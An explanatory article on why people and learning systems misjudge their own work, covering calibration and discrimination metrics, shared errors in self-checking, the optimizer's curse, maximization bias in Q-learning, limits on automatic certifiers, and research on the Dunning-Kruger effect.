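# Why learning systems misjudge their own behaviour, and what outside feedback corrects them

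## What does it mean for a learning system to evaluate itself?

Self-evaluation is a system's judgement of how good its own output, action or ability is. Examples include a student deciding that an essay is ready to hand in and a chess program scoring the position it has just moved into. A system usually judges an action with the same knowledge that produced it, a difficulty that psychologists, statisticians, weather forecasters and machine learning researchers keep running into when they study self-evaluation.

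A case from school arithmetic shows how this happens. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose sums looked random to his teacher for much of a school year. For a word problem that required adding 2975 and 1828, he answered 3191 instead of 4803. He followed a consistent rule. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units. From right to left, 5 + 8 = 13 gave him 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 gave 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. He made the same mistake in multiplication. The researchers remark that his answers were nearly perfect when judged by his own procedure.

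Now suppose the boy marks his own page. He works through 2975 + 1828 again, gets 3191 again, and ticks it. Extra care would not help, because he was careful the first time. He would give himself full marks, believing his answers were correct.

The boy is a *learner*, meaning any system that changes its behaviour through experience, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. The *ground truth* is the actual correctness or value of what the learner produced, here the fact that the sum is 4803. An *outside judge* is anything that scores the learner's behaviour independently of the learner's beliefs, such as the answer key at the back of the book, a measured outcome, a software test or another person. Outside judges make mistakes too. The boy's teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well as arithmetic, although he had set the problem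 up correctly. A classmate with the same faulty rule would mark 3191 correct.

A *blind spot* is a class of cases in which a learner is wrong and its self-evaluation does not detect the error. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) distinguish slips, where pupils do something they did not intend, from "bugs", which are precise faulty variants of a correct procedure. They attribute a bug to a pupil only if it predicts the exact digits of the pupil's wrong answers across a whole test. In one bug, the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, and so gets 57 for 81 − 38. The same rule gives the right answer to 89 − 38 and to every other subtraction that needs no borrowing. The pupil's blind spot is the set of problems that need borrowing, because nothing on the page shows the pupil that the rule fails there.

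A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what is wanted, and pressure to raise it can make it a less accurate measure. A teacher who wants pupils to understand subtraction might count correct answers on a worksheet. If the worksheet has no borrowing problems, a pupil using the faulty rule earns full marks, and a pupil who can choose the problems can raise the count by picking easy ones.

### Three questions a self-evaluation can answer

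People use "self-evaluation" to mean three tasks. The first is to say which of several outputs is best, as when a pupil has two answers to the same sum and must hand in one. This requires only a ranking, without scores. The second is to estimate how likely a single output is to be right. The third is to estimate how good the system is overall, for instance what share of the questions on a test it will answer correctly.

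A system can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. A pupil may know from old report cards that they get about 70% of their sums right, but not know which ones. The review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* counts people as calibrated if they believe they got 75% of a set of face-name pairs correct and did, even if they don't know which pairs they missed. Researchers therefore score the levels separately. *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals* compares performance with people's confidence in single decisions ("local" calibration) and with their confidence about a whole task ("global" calibration).

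A system can also choose badly among its outputs even when its confidence in single outputs looks well informed. For example, a pupil who has noticed that they get long sums wrong more often than short ones will sensibly be less confident in their answers to long sums. But that doesn't help them choose between two answers to the same long sum.

In machine learning, a *reward signal* is a number that the training set-up assigns to what a system did, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. Training changes the system so that actions with high reward become more frequent. A *value estimate* is the system's own prediction of the reward still to come from its present situation. The rules of the game determine the reward for a win from outside the system, while the system produces the value estimate itself, which can be far off until rewards correct it.

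A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes an answer by *sampling*. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers, so choosing the best of several outputs is a common problem with these systems. The probabilities measure how likely words are to come next, so a false sentence can have a high probability.

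### Calibration and discrimination

Any learner that attaches a probability to its answers can go wrong in two separate ways. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and frequency of success: of the claims made at 80%, 80% should turn out right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

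where $\hat{Y}$ is the system's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence. *Overconfidence* is average confidence minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its overall level. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, illustrate how it differs from calibration with a doctor who gives every newborn a 50% chance of being a boy. Half of newborns are boys, so the doctor is perfectly calibrated, but the predictions are useless because they don't distinguish boys from girls.

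They also describe a subtler case, in which a doctor gives some babies a 75% chance of an outcome and others a 25% chance, and the outcome occurs at those rates. The doctor knows something about babies, but is 75% sure of every verdict, because a 25% chance that the outcome will occur is a 75% chance that it won't. The doctor's confidence therefore doesn't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Self-evaluation concerns knowledge of one's own errors, which is different from knowledge of the world.

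Three measures recur in this literature. The oldest goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau. The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

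Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The score mixes calibration with discrimination, but the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take it apart. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, gives the split. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts at $p_k$ and a success rate of $\bar{y}_k$, and let $\bar{y}$ be the success rate overall. Then

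$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k - \bar{y}_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}).$$

The first term penalises poor calibration. The second rewards discrimination, which forecasters call resolution. The third depends only on the success rate, so the predicted probabilities don't affect it.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) looks at calibration alone. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) introduces it as one widely used measure. Since confidence can take any value, an evaluator sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ equally wide bins by stated confidence, compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

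$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Many studies instead use the correlation between confidence and accuracy, but Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that response biases distort it.

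### Ten answers, two pupils

Suppose two pupils, Ada and Ben, take the same ten-question test. Both get the same six questions right, and they write down how sure they are of each answer. Ada knows she usually gets 60% of such questions right, so she writes 60% every time. Ben writes either 95% or 85% for each answer.

| Answer | Outcome | Ada's confidence | Ada's squared error | Ben's confidence | Ben's squared error |
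|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | right | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 0.36 | 85% | 0.7225 |
| 4 | right | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 5 | right | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 6 | wrong | 60% | 0.36 | 85% | 0.7225 |
| 7 | right | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 0.36 | 85% | 0.7225 |
| 9 | right | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
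| 10 | wrong | 60% | 0.36 | 85% | 0.7225 |
| **Average** | 60% right | 60% | **0.24** | 91% | **0.29** |

Ada is perfectly calibrated. Her ECE is 0 because all her answers fall in one bin, where her confidence and accuracy are both 60%. Her AUROC is 0.5 because she gives every answer the same confidence. Her six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs, and all of them are ties.

Ben is overconfident by 31 percentage points overall. He is underconfident by 0.05 on the six answers he got right and overconfident by 0.85 on the four he got wrong. His ECE is 0.37, which is higher than 0.31 because ECE adds up gaps in both directions instead of letting them cancel. But his AUROC is 1, because in all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, he gave the right one higher confidence.

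Ada has the better Brier score, 0.24 against Ben's 0.29. But a teacher with time to recheck only four answers would much prefer Ben's numbers, because his four least confident answers are exactly the four mistakes. Four answers picked at random from Ada's page would include 1.6 mistakes on average. In Murphy's split, Ada's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24, with no penalty for poor calibration and no credit for discrimination. Ben's is 0.29 − 0.24 + 0.24. He gets all the credit for discrimination that the test allows, but his penalty for poor calibration is larger.

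The Brier score is also better when the task is easy. A pupil who gets 99 out of 100 questions right and writes 99% each time scores about 0.01, despite showing no more discrimination than Ada.

### What a few known outcomes can repair

Ben needs little feedback to correct his overconfidence. Suppose someone marks the test and tells him only his total, six out of ten. He can subtract 31 percentage points from each of his confidence ratings, which turns 95% into 64% and 85% into 54%. His Brier score drops to 0.19, better than Ada's, and the ranking of his answers by confidence does not change. Because he has only one number to estimate, a small sample is enough. With 25 marked answers and a true success rate near 60%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 10 points, so a gap of 31 points would normally be detectable.

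Engineers make the same kind of repair to neural networks. In Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues review, an engineer converts the network's raw score $z$ for an answer into a new confidence $\sigma(az + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The engineer chooses $a$ and $b$ from examples with known answers, without changing the network. As long as $a$ is positive, higher scores still get higher confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. *Forecast verification* treats AUROC as a measure of "potential usefulness" because a biased forecast that separates cases well may need only recalibration.

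No similar correction works for Ada, because her total already matches her prediction. She states 60% confidence on all ten questions, so any formula that adjusts her stated confidence will return the same number for all ten. She needs information about the questions themselves, for example that the ones she misses all involve a carry. A list of right and wrong marks might let her work that out, but only if she can see what the missed questions have in common.

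Experiments with people show much the same split. Stone and Opel recount a 1980 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, whose volunteers answered 200 general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and saw their calibration results after each session. Calibration improved, mostly after the first session, but discrimination did not. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, asked 518 people whether a brief display held more Xs or more Os and how confident they were. About half saw "correct" or "wrong" after each trial. Even over seven days and 3,500 trials, this feedback did not make confidence a better guide to which decisions were right, though it did improve calibration. The study measured calibration indirectly, by whether the more skilled participants were also more confident, and did not test whether any participant's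 answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time.

Stone and Opel compared the two repairs in an experiment that showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Between two rounds of 100 slides, one group received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice, another heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a control group received neither. On the hard slides, the graph group's overconfidence fell from 19 points to 11, but their discrimination did not improve. On the easy slides, the same group went from 4 points overconfident to 2 points underconfident, which suggests that they had lowered their confidence on all their answers without learning which ones to doubt.

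The lecture had the opposite effect. On the hard slides, it raised accuracy from 57% to 71% and sharply improved discrimination, but overconfidence stayed at about 18 points. On the easy slides, overconfidence rose from 4 points to 11 because the students' confidence grew more than their accuracy.

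## Why does a system that makes a mistake tend to miss it when checking?

### Errors that the checker shares

If the boy who wrote 3191 for 2975 + 1828 marks his own page, he ticks the wrong answer because he still follows the faulty rule. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that the judge makes for the same reason as the system it judges. A slip, such as misreading a 7 as a 1, is different because he would probably read the digit correctly on the next look.

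Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Ten of the wrong answers come from a false belief that the system still holds when it checks, so it approves them every time. The other ten are slips, and each check catches 90% of the slips that remain. Assume that the system corrects every error it catches and never rejects a right answer.

| Checking | Wrong answers from the false belief | Slips | Total wrong |
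|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One self-check | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Two self-checks | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Unlimited self-checks | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One check by a judge with independent knowledge, who misses 10% of all errors | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In general, if a system gets a share $w$ of its answers wrong, a fraction $s$ of those errors are shared, and each check catches a fraction $c$ of the rest, then the share still wrong after $k$ checks is

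$$w\,\big[\,s + (1-s)(1-c)^k\,\big].$$

More self-checks, or more careful ones, shrink only the $(1-c)^k$ term. Even a self-check that catches every slip leaves ten errors. An independent judge who misses 40% of all errors leaves eight, which is fewer than any amount of self-checking can achieve here.

Real checkers sometimes reject right answers. If every checker in the example rejected 5% of the 80 right answers, and the system replaced the rejected answers with wrong ones, each case would have four more errors: 15 after one self-check and 6 after the independent judge. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves a version of the same result for groups of critics. If the critics share a blind spot, adding more of them cannot reduce the error rate below a fixed floor. Lowering that floor takes new evidence, tools, human expertise or formal checks.

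How many errors two judges share has to be measured, and language models share many. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of this agreement, because models that gave the same correct answer would all be marked wrong.

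When a model checks its own work, the checker and the author should share even more errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on medical questions about images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models, including itself, in a fresh session and without being told which model had written them. Even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that different models also accept more of each other's wrong answers the more similar their solutions tend to be.

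### Choosing the option with the highest rating

A system with no false beliefs can still overrate the output it chooses. Suppose a writer has ten drafts, each with a true value of 0, and rates each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The writer is as likely to rate a draft too low as too high. But the draft with the highest rating usually has a large error in its favour, and its rating averages about 1.5.

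Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ its estimate, which is right on average. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat{v}_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat{v}_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat{v}_b - v_b.$$

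The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than $c$. The last term averages zero, so the overestimate of the chosen option averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the options to be equally good.

The size of the overestimate depends on how many options there are and how close their true values are. With equal true values and the same noise as before, it is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, it falls to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to an error in their simulation in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, the overestimate is only 0.07, because the best option nearly always gets the highest estimate.

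One remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value one would have expected beforehand. If the true values of drafts vary with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0, and the rating errors do too, the best guess for a draft rated 1.5 is 0.75. This correction removes the bias, but as Ben-Haim points out, it requires knowing those distributions. A system that underestimates the size of its rating errors will correct too little.

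Selection inflates scores even when answers are marked against a key. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied public rankings of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, and the researchers estimate that selection inflated that score by 0.9 percentage points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

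The inflation can be much larger when a system makes many small choices using the same few questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a set of questions with known answers. With 16 questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

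In one test, a newer model started from instructions that already worked well. With 16 questions, the scores suggested gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the unused questions fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed this bias on average, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

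### How overestimates build up during learning

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, the same bias can grow from one update to the next. A standard method, *Q-learning*, keeps a value estimate $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. When an action earns a reward $r$ and leads to a new situation $s'$, the program moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

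where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the second term, the program uses the same estimates to pick the best next action and to say how good that action is. Researchers in this field call the resulting overestimate *maximization bias*.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out its size for a simple case. If $n$ actions are equally good and the error in each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, one update overestimates by an average of

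$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With five actions and errors of up to 0.3, the estimate is too high by 0.2 on average before discounting. The program then uses this inflated estimate to update its estimate for the previous situation, and repeats this for earlier situations. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot to reach a goal for a reward of 1, the most it could earn. In one of their less successful set-ups, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more.

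In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) had a program play roulette, choosing among 170 kinds of one-dollar bet, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stopping for a payoff of zero. After 100,000 trials, standard Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. The program had received real results throughout, but each result covered only one spin, and the program added its own inflated estimate of all the later ones. With van Hasselt's discount factor, $\gamma = 0.95$, overestimating each step by a dollar adds up to $20. Q-learning eventually reaches the right values under suitable conditions, but here it was still far from them.

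Van Hasselt's solution was to separate choosing an action from rating it. The program learns two sets of estimates from different experiences, then uses one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. In the example of the ten drafts, another reader would rate the winner. That reader's errors are unrelated to why the draft won, so the new rating averages 0, which is correct.

Double estimation corrects the rating, but it doesn't guarantee a better choice. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the best option gets the highest estimate only 73% of the time. The second rating is right on average for whichever option won, but because a worse option sometimes wins, it averages less than 1, the value of the best option. Van Hasselt therefore warns that the method can underestimate the best action's value, and calls it "not a full solution".

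Double estimation also depends on the two sets of errors being independent. If both readers believe that long drafts are better, the second will also overrate a long draft chosen by the first. Double DQN, a popular later version, avoids training a second neural network by using a slightly older copy of the first to rate its choices. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, point out that this only partly separates choosing from rating. When they trained two sets of estimates instead, overestimation fell further, and average performance across 57 Atari games improved.

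### Can a system learn anything from its own output?

There is also a general argument that self-checking cannot teach a system anything about the world. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $M$ everything the system has stored, and $R$ any review it computes from $M$ alone. The *data processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, states that

$$I(W;R) \le I(W;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rereading, rewording or voting among one's own answers cannot increase this quantity. Random choices don't help either if they are unrelated to $W$. Someone who has never learned which of two towns is larger can't find out by thinking about it for longer.

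In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) raise this objection and reply that a system may contain information it has trouble using. The inequality ignores how much computation it takes to use that information. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, but someone who tries the primes in order has to test 23 of them to find that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. Similarly, solving a Sudoku can take many false starts, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking at its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

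Huang and colleagues give the example of a language model, which can easily compute the probability of a complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. But finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. A model can therefore write several answers and pick one it rates higher than its usual answer. Whether that answer is also more accurate depends on how well the model's ratings track the truth. Researchers study this relationship under the names *generation-verification gap* and *sharpening*.

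Even the boy with the carrying problem might have caught his mistake this way. If he can subtract correctly, he can work out that 3191 − 1828 is 1363, not 2975. He would then know that he had made a mistake, but not whether it was in his addition or his subtraction.

A system can catch its own error more easily when the error conflicts with something else it knows. Errors in sums, puzzles and computer programs often create such conflicts, but a false belief about a date or a person may not. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* notes that spotting an error then takes about as much expertise as giving the right answer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests that this problem grows as language models improve. Weak models often contradict themselves, so a checker can easily reject their errors. Strong models more often make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, so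 the finished answer looks sound.

### Why no program can be a perfect judge of improvement

A result from the theory of computation limits what any automatic checker can do. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a system that proposes changes to its own program and a *certifier* $V$ that accepts or rejects each one. The certifier must be *total computable*, meaning it is a program that always stops with an answer. They ask whether such a certifier could accept every true improvement and nothing else.

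The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. An improvement is a change from a program that scores 0 to one that scores 1. Suppose a perfect certifier $V$ exists.

1. Take a program $p$ that always outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a program $q$ that runs $V$ on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$. If $V$ accepts, $q$ outputs 0. If $V$ rejects, $q$ outputs 1.
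3. This definition refers to itself, but a classical theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can use their own code in this way, so $q$ exists. Because $V$ always stops, $q$ does too.
4. If $V$ accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no improvement, so $V$ was wrong to accept it.
5. If $V$ rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement, so $V$ was wrong to reject it.

Either way $V$ makes a mistake, so no perfect certifier exists. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953, which says that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. They also show that randomness doesn't help. If a certifier made random choices and erred at most a third of the time on every proposal, another program could try every possible sequence of those choices, take the majority verdict and so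 be a perfect certifier. Keeping the certifier's code secret makes $q$ harder to write, but $q$ still exists.

The theorem has little bearing on ordinary checking because it concerns a guarantee over all possible programs. A single proposal that the certifier gets wrong breaks the guarantee, and the proof builds that proposal around the certifier's own code. A certifier could fail on $q$ and still be right about every change that anyone actually suggests. The theorem also doesn't explain why self-checks are worse than outside checks, since it applies equally to an outside judge that is a computer program. It doesn't cover a certifier that consults a person, but that is no evidence that the person would judge correctly.

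Time limits remove the paradox. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and the system proposes a fixed number of changes. A certifier can then run each proposal for $T$ steps and check the result. The trick with $q$ no longer works, because $q$ would have to run the whole certifier inside itself. That takes more than $T$ steps, so $q$ runs out of time and scores 0.

The score with a time limit is only a proxy, however, and Moser and colleagues show how it can mislead. For example, a program might solve all ten tasks on a test, but too slowly to meet the time limit, so its measured score is 0. If an update makes it solve one task quickly but give up on another, the measured score rises to 1 and the certifier accepts the update, although the program now solves only nine tasks. After five such updates, the measured score is 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to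 5. This happens even though the certifier measured every program correctly and no program was designed to fool it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would have revealed the loss.

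## How accurately do people judge their own performance?

Psychologists test how accurately people judge their own abilities by comparing their self-ratings with test results, grades or supervisors' ratings. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of such comparisons. The average correlation between self-rated and measured ability was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures follow bell curves, then of two randomly chosen people, the one with the higher self-rating also has the higher measured ability about 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

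People judged their language skills best, with a correlation of 0.63 between self-ratings and performance, and their skill with nonverbal signals worst, with 0.09. Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains much of this difference. Language learners often find out whether they used the right word, but someone who guesses from a friend's face that the friend is lying rarely learns the truth. People were also better at rating specific skills (0.28) than broad ones (0.18). Ratings made after taking the test were hardly more accurate (0.29) than ratings made before it (0.27).

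Some of the mismatch comes from the measures, because a short test or a supervisor's opinion is also an imperfect guide to ability. Ten of the meta-analyses reported correlations with and without a correction for measurement error, and the correction raised the average from 0.27 to 0.35. A correlation also can't show whether people overrate themselves, because it would stay the same if everyone added 20 points to their self-rating.

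Doctors need to know their weaknesses because they choose much of their own further training. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, found 17 studies that checked doctors' self-ratings against an outside measure, such as an exam or a supervisor's rating. In seven of the studies' 20 comparisons, doctors who rated themselves higher tended to do better. The other 13 showed little or no relationship between self-rating and performance, or an inverse one.

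In one study, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms from evidence-based medicine, then explained the terms to an interviewer who did not know their ratings. Their explanations rarely matched their self-ratings and never exceeded them. In another study, doctors who thought they were better at detecting patients' hidden emotions detected them less accurately than their colleagues did. Davis and colleagues considered the evidence "suboptimal in quality". They did not pool the results because the studies measured different skills in different ways. That leaves the count of 13 out of 20, which is only a rough guide because it gives small and large studies equal weight. In several of the studies, the least skilled doctors rated themselves least accurately.

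### Unskilled and unaware

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) proposed a reason for this pattern. In many fields, the skill needed to do a task is the same skill needed to judge it. People who don't know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and fail to notice the errors. Kruger and Dunning call this a "dual burden".

They tested the idea on students at Cornell University. After a test, the students estimated their percentile, the percentage of fellow students who did worse. In three of the four studies, they also estimated how many questions they got right. The table shows the averages for the lowest-scoring quarter in each study.

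| Test | Students in the study | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Right answers | Estimated right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how funny jokes are | 65 | 12 | 58 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 62 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

For the jokes, professional comedians supplied the standard, and students estimated their general ability to recognise what is funny.

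The highest-scoring quarter of students ranked themselves too low. On the grammar test, they were at the 89th percentile but estimated the 70th. But they knew roughly how many questions they had got right. They estimated 16.9, and the true average was 16.4. Kruger and Dunning concluded that these students had overestimated how well everyone else had done.

To check this, they invited the best and worst grammar students back a few weeks later to grade five other students' tests. The grades the best students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the worst students. After seeing the other tests, the best students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the worst students did not lower theirs, even though the five tests included better work than their own.

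The card puzzles tested this more directly. Each puzzle showed four cards and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other", and students had to pick the cards they would need to turn over to check the rule. After the test, half the students spent about ten minutes on a written lesson in solving such puzzles, while the other half did something unrelated. Then everyone marked their own answers as right or wrong.

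Among the lowest-scoring quarter, students who had taken the lesson correctly judged whether their answers were right or wrong for 9.3 of ten questions on average, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. The lesson also lowered their estimate of how many they had got right from 5.3 to 1.0. Students who looked at their answers again without the lesson raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3, which made it slightly less accurate.

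This result fits the dual burden, but it covers an unusually simple case. These students had got nearly every puzzle wrong, so a student who marked all ten answers as wrong would have judged about 9.7 of them correctly, on average. The lesson taught them that their whole method was faulty, just as an explanation of carrying would have taught the boy that his was. The study did not test whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones in a mixed set.

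Kruger and Dunning expect the dual burden only when someone knows enough to produce an answer but not enough to see that it is wrong. A basketball coach may know what a good shot looks like without being able to make one. People who don't speak Slovenian recognise that they can't translate its proverbs, because no answer comes to mind.

### How statistics can produce the same pattern

Critics soon pointed out that the percentile figures would look much the same even if low scorers were no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. One reason is *regression to the mean*. When two measures are imperfectly related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, so students with very low scores usually give themselves ratings that are less low. The other reason is the *better-than-average effect*, people's general tendency to rate themselves above average.

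A simulated class shows how these combine. Suppose every student, whatever their skill, estimates their percentile by the same rule:

$$\text{estimate} = 66 + 0.2 \times (\text{actual percentile} - 50) + \text{error},$$

where the error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −24 and 24. The 66 is the better-than-average effect, and the 0.2 means that everyone has the same weak sense of where they stand. In a large class, the averages are as follows.

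| Quarter of the class | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 58.5 | +46 |
| Second | 37.5 | 63.5 | +26 |
| Third | 62.5 | 68.5 | +6 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 73.5 | −14 |

Kruger and Dunning's joke study and the simulated class gave nearly the same results, even though all the simulated students have equal insight. In both, the average self-rating was at the 66th percentile and the lowest quarter overestimated themselves by 46 points. The correlation between self-rating and ability was 0.39 in the joke study and 0.38 in the simulated class.

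Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that regression alone should produce errors of equal size at both ends, whereas the lowest quarter in their studies was nearly four times as far off as the highest. They were right about regression alone, but adding the same amount to everyone's estimate makes the errors unequal. If the simulated students' estimates centred on 50, the lowest quarter would overestimate by 30 points and the highest would underestimate by 30. Because the estimates centre on 66, which is 16 points higher, the lowest quarter overestimates by 46 and the highest underestimates by 14.

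The gap between estimated and actual performance also looks larger in ranks than in scores, according to a critique in Scientific American. On the logical reasoning test, the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their rank by 50 percentile points but their score by 4.6 questions out of 20, or 23 percentage points.

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller (2002) tested the statistical explanation in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* They found the usual pattern in a new group of students, but no evidence that it came from differences in metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. When they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect, low scorers' errors were no longer larger than high scorers'.

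In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) looked for two patterns that the simulated class could not produce. If low ability impairs self-judgement, low scorers' self-ratings should be more scattered than high scorers', and the line relating self-ratings to ability should curve. Neither pattern appeared among 929 people who rated their own intelligence and took a reasoning test. But rating one's own intelligence is vaguer than marking a grammar test, so an effect might still exist for skills with definite rules.

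In *A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect Supports Insensitivity to Evidence in Low Performers* (2021), Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths modelled a person who starts with a belief about their ability and updates it according to how well each answer seems to have gone. The model produced the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which low scorers overestimate their performance, even when everyone was equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. But in two large replications of the grammar and logic studies, a version in which low scorers were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones fitted the data better.

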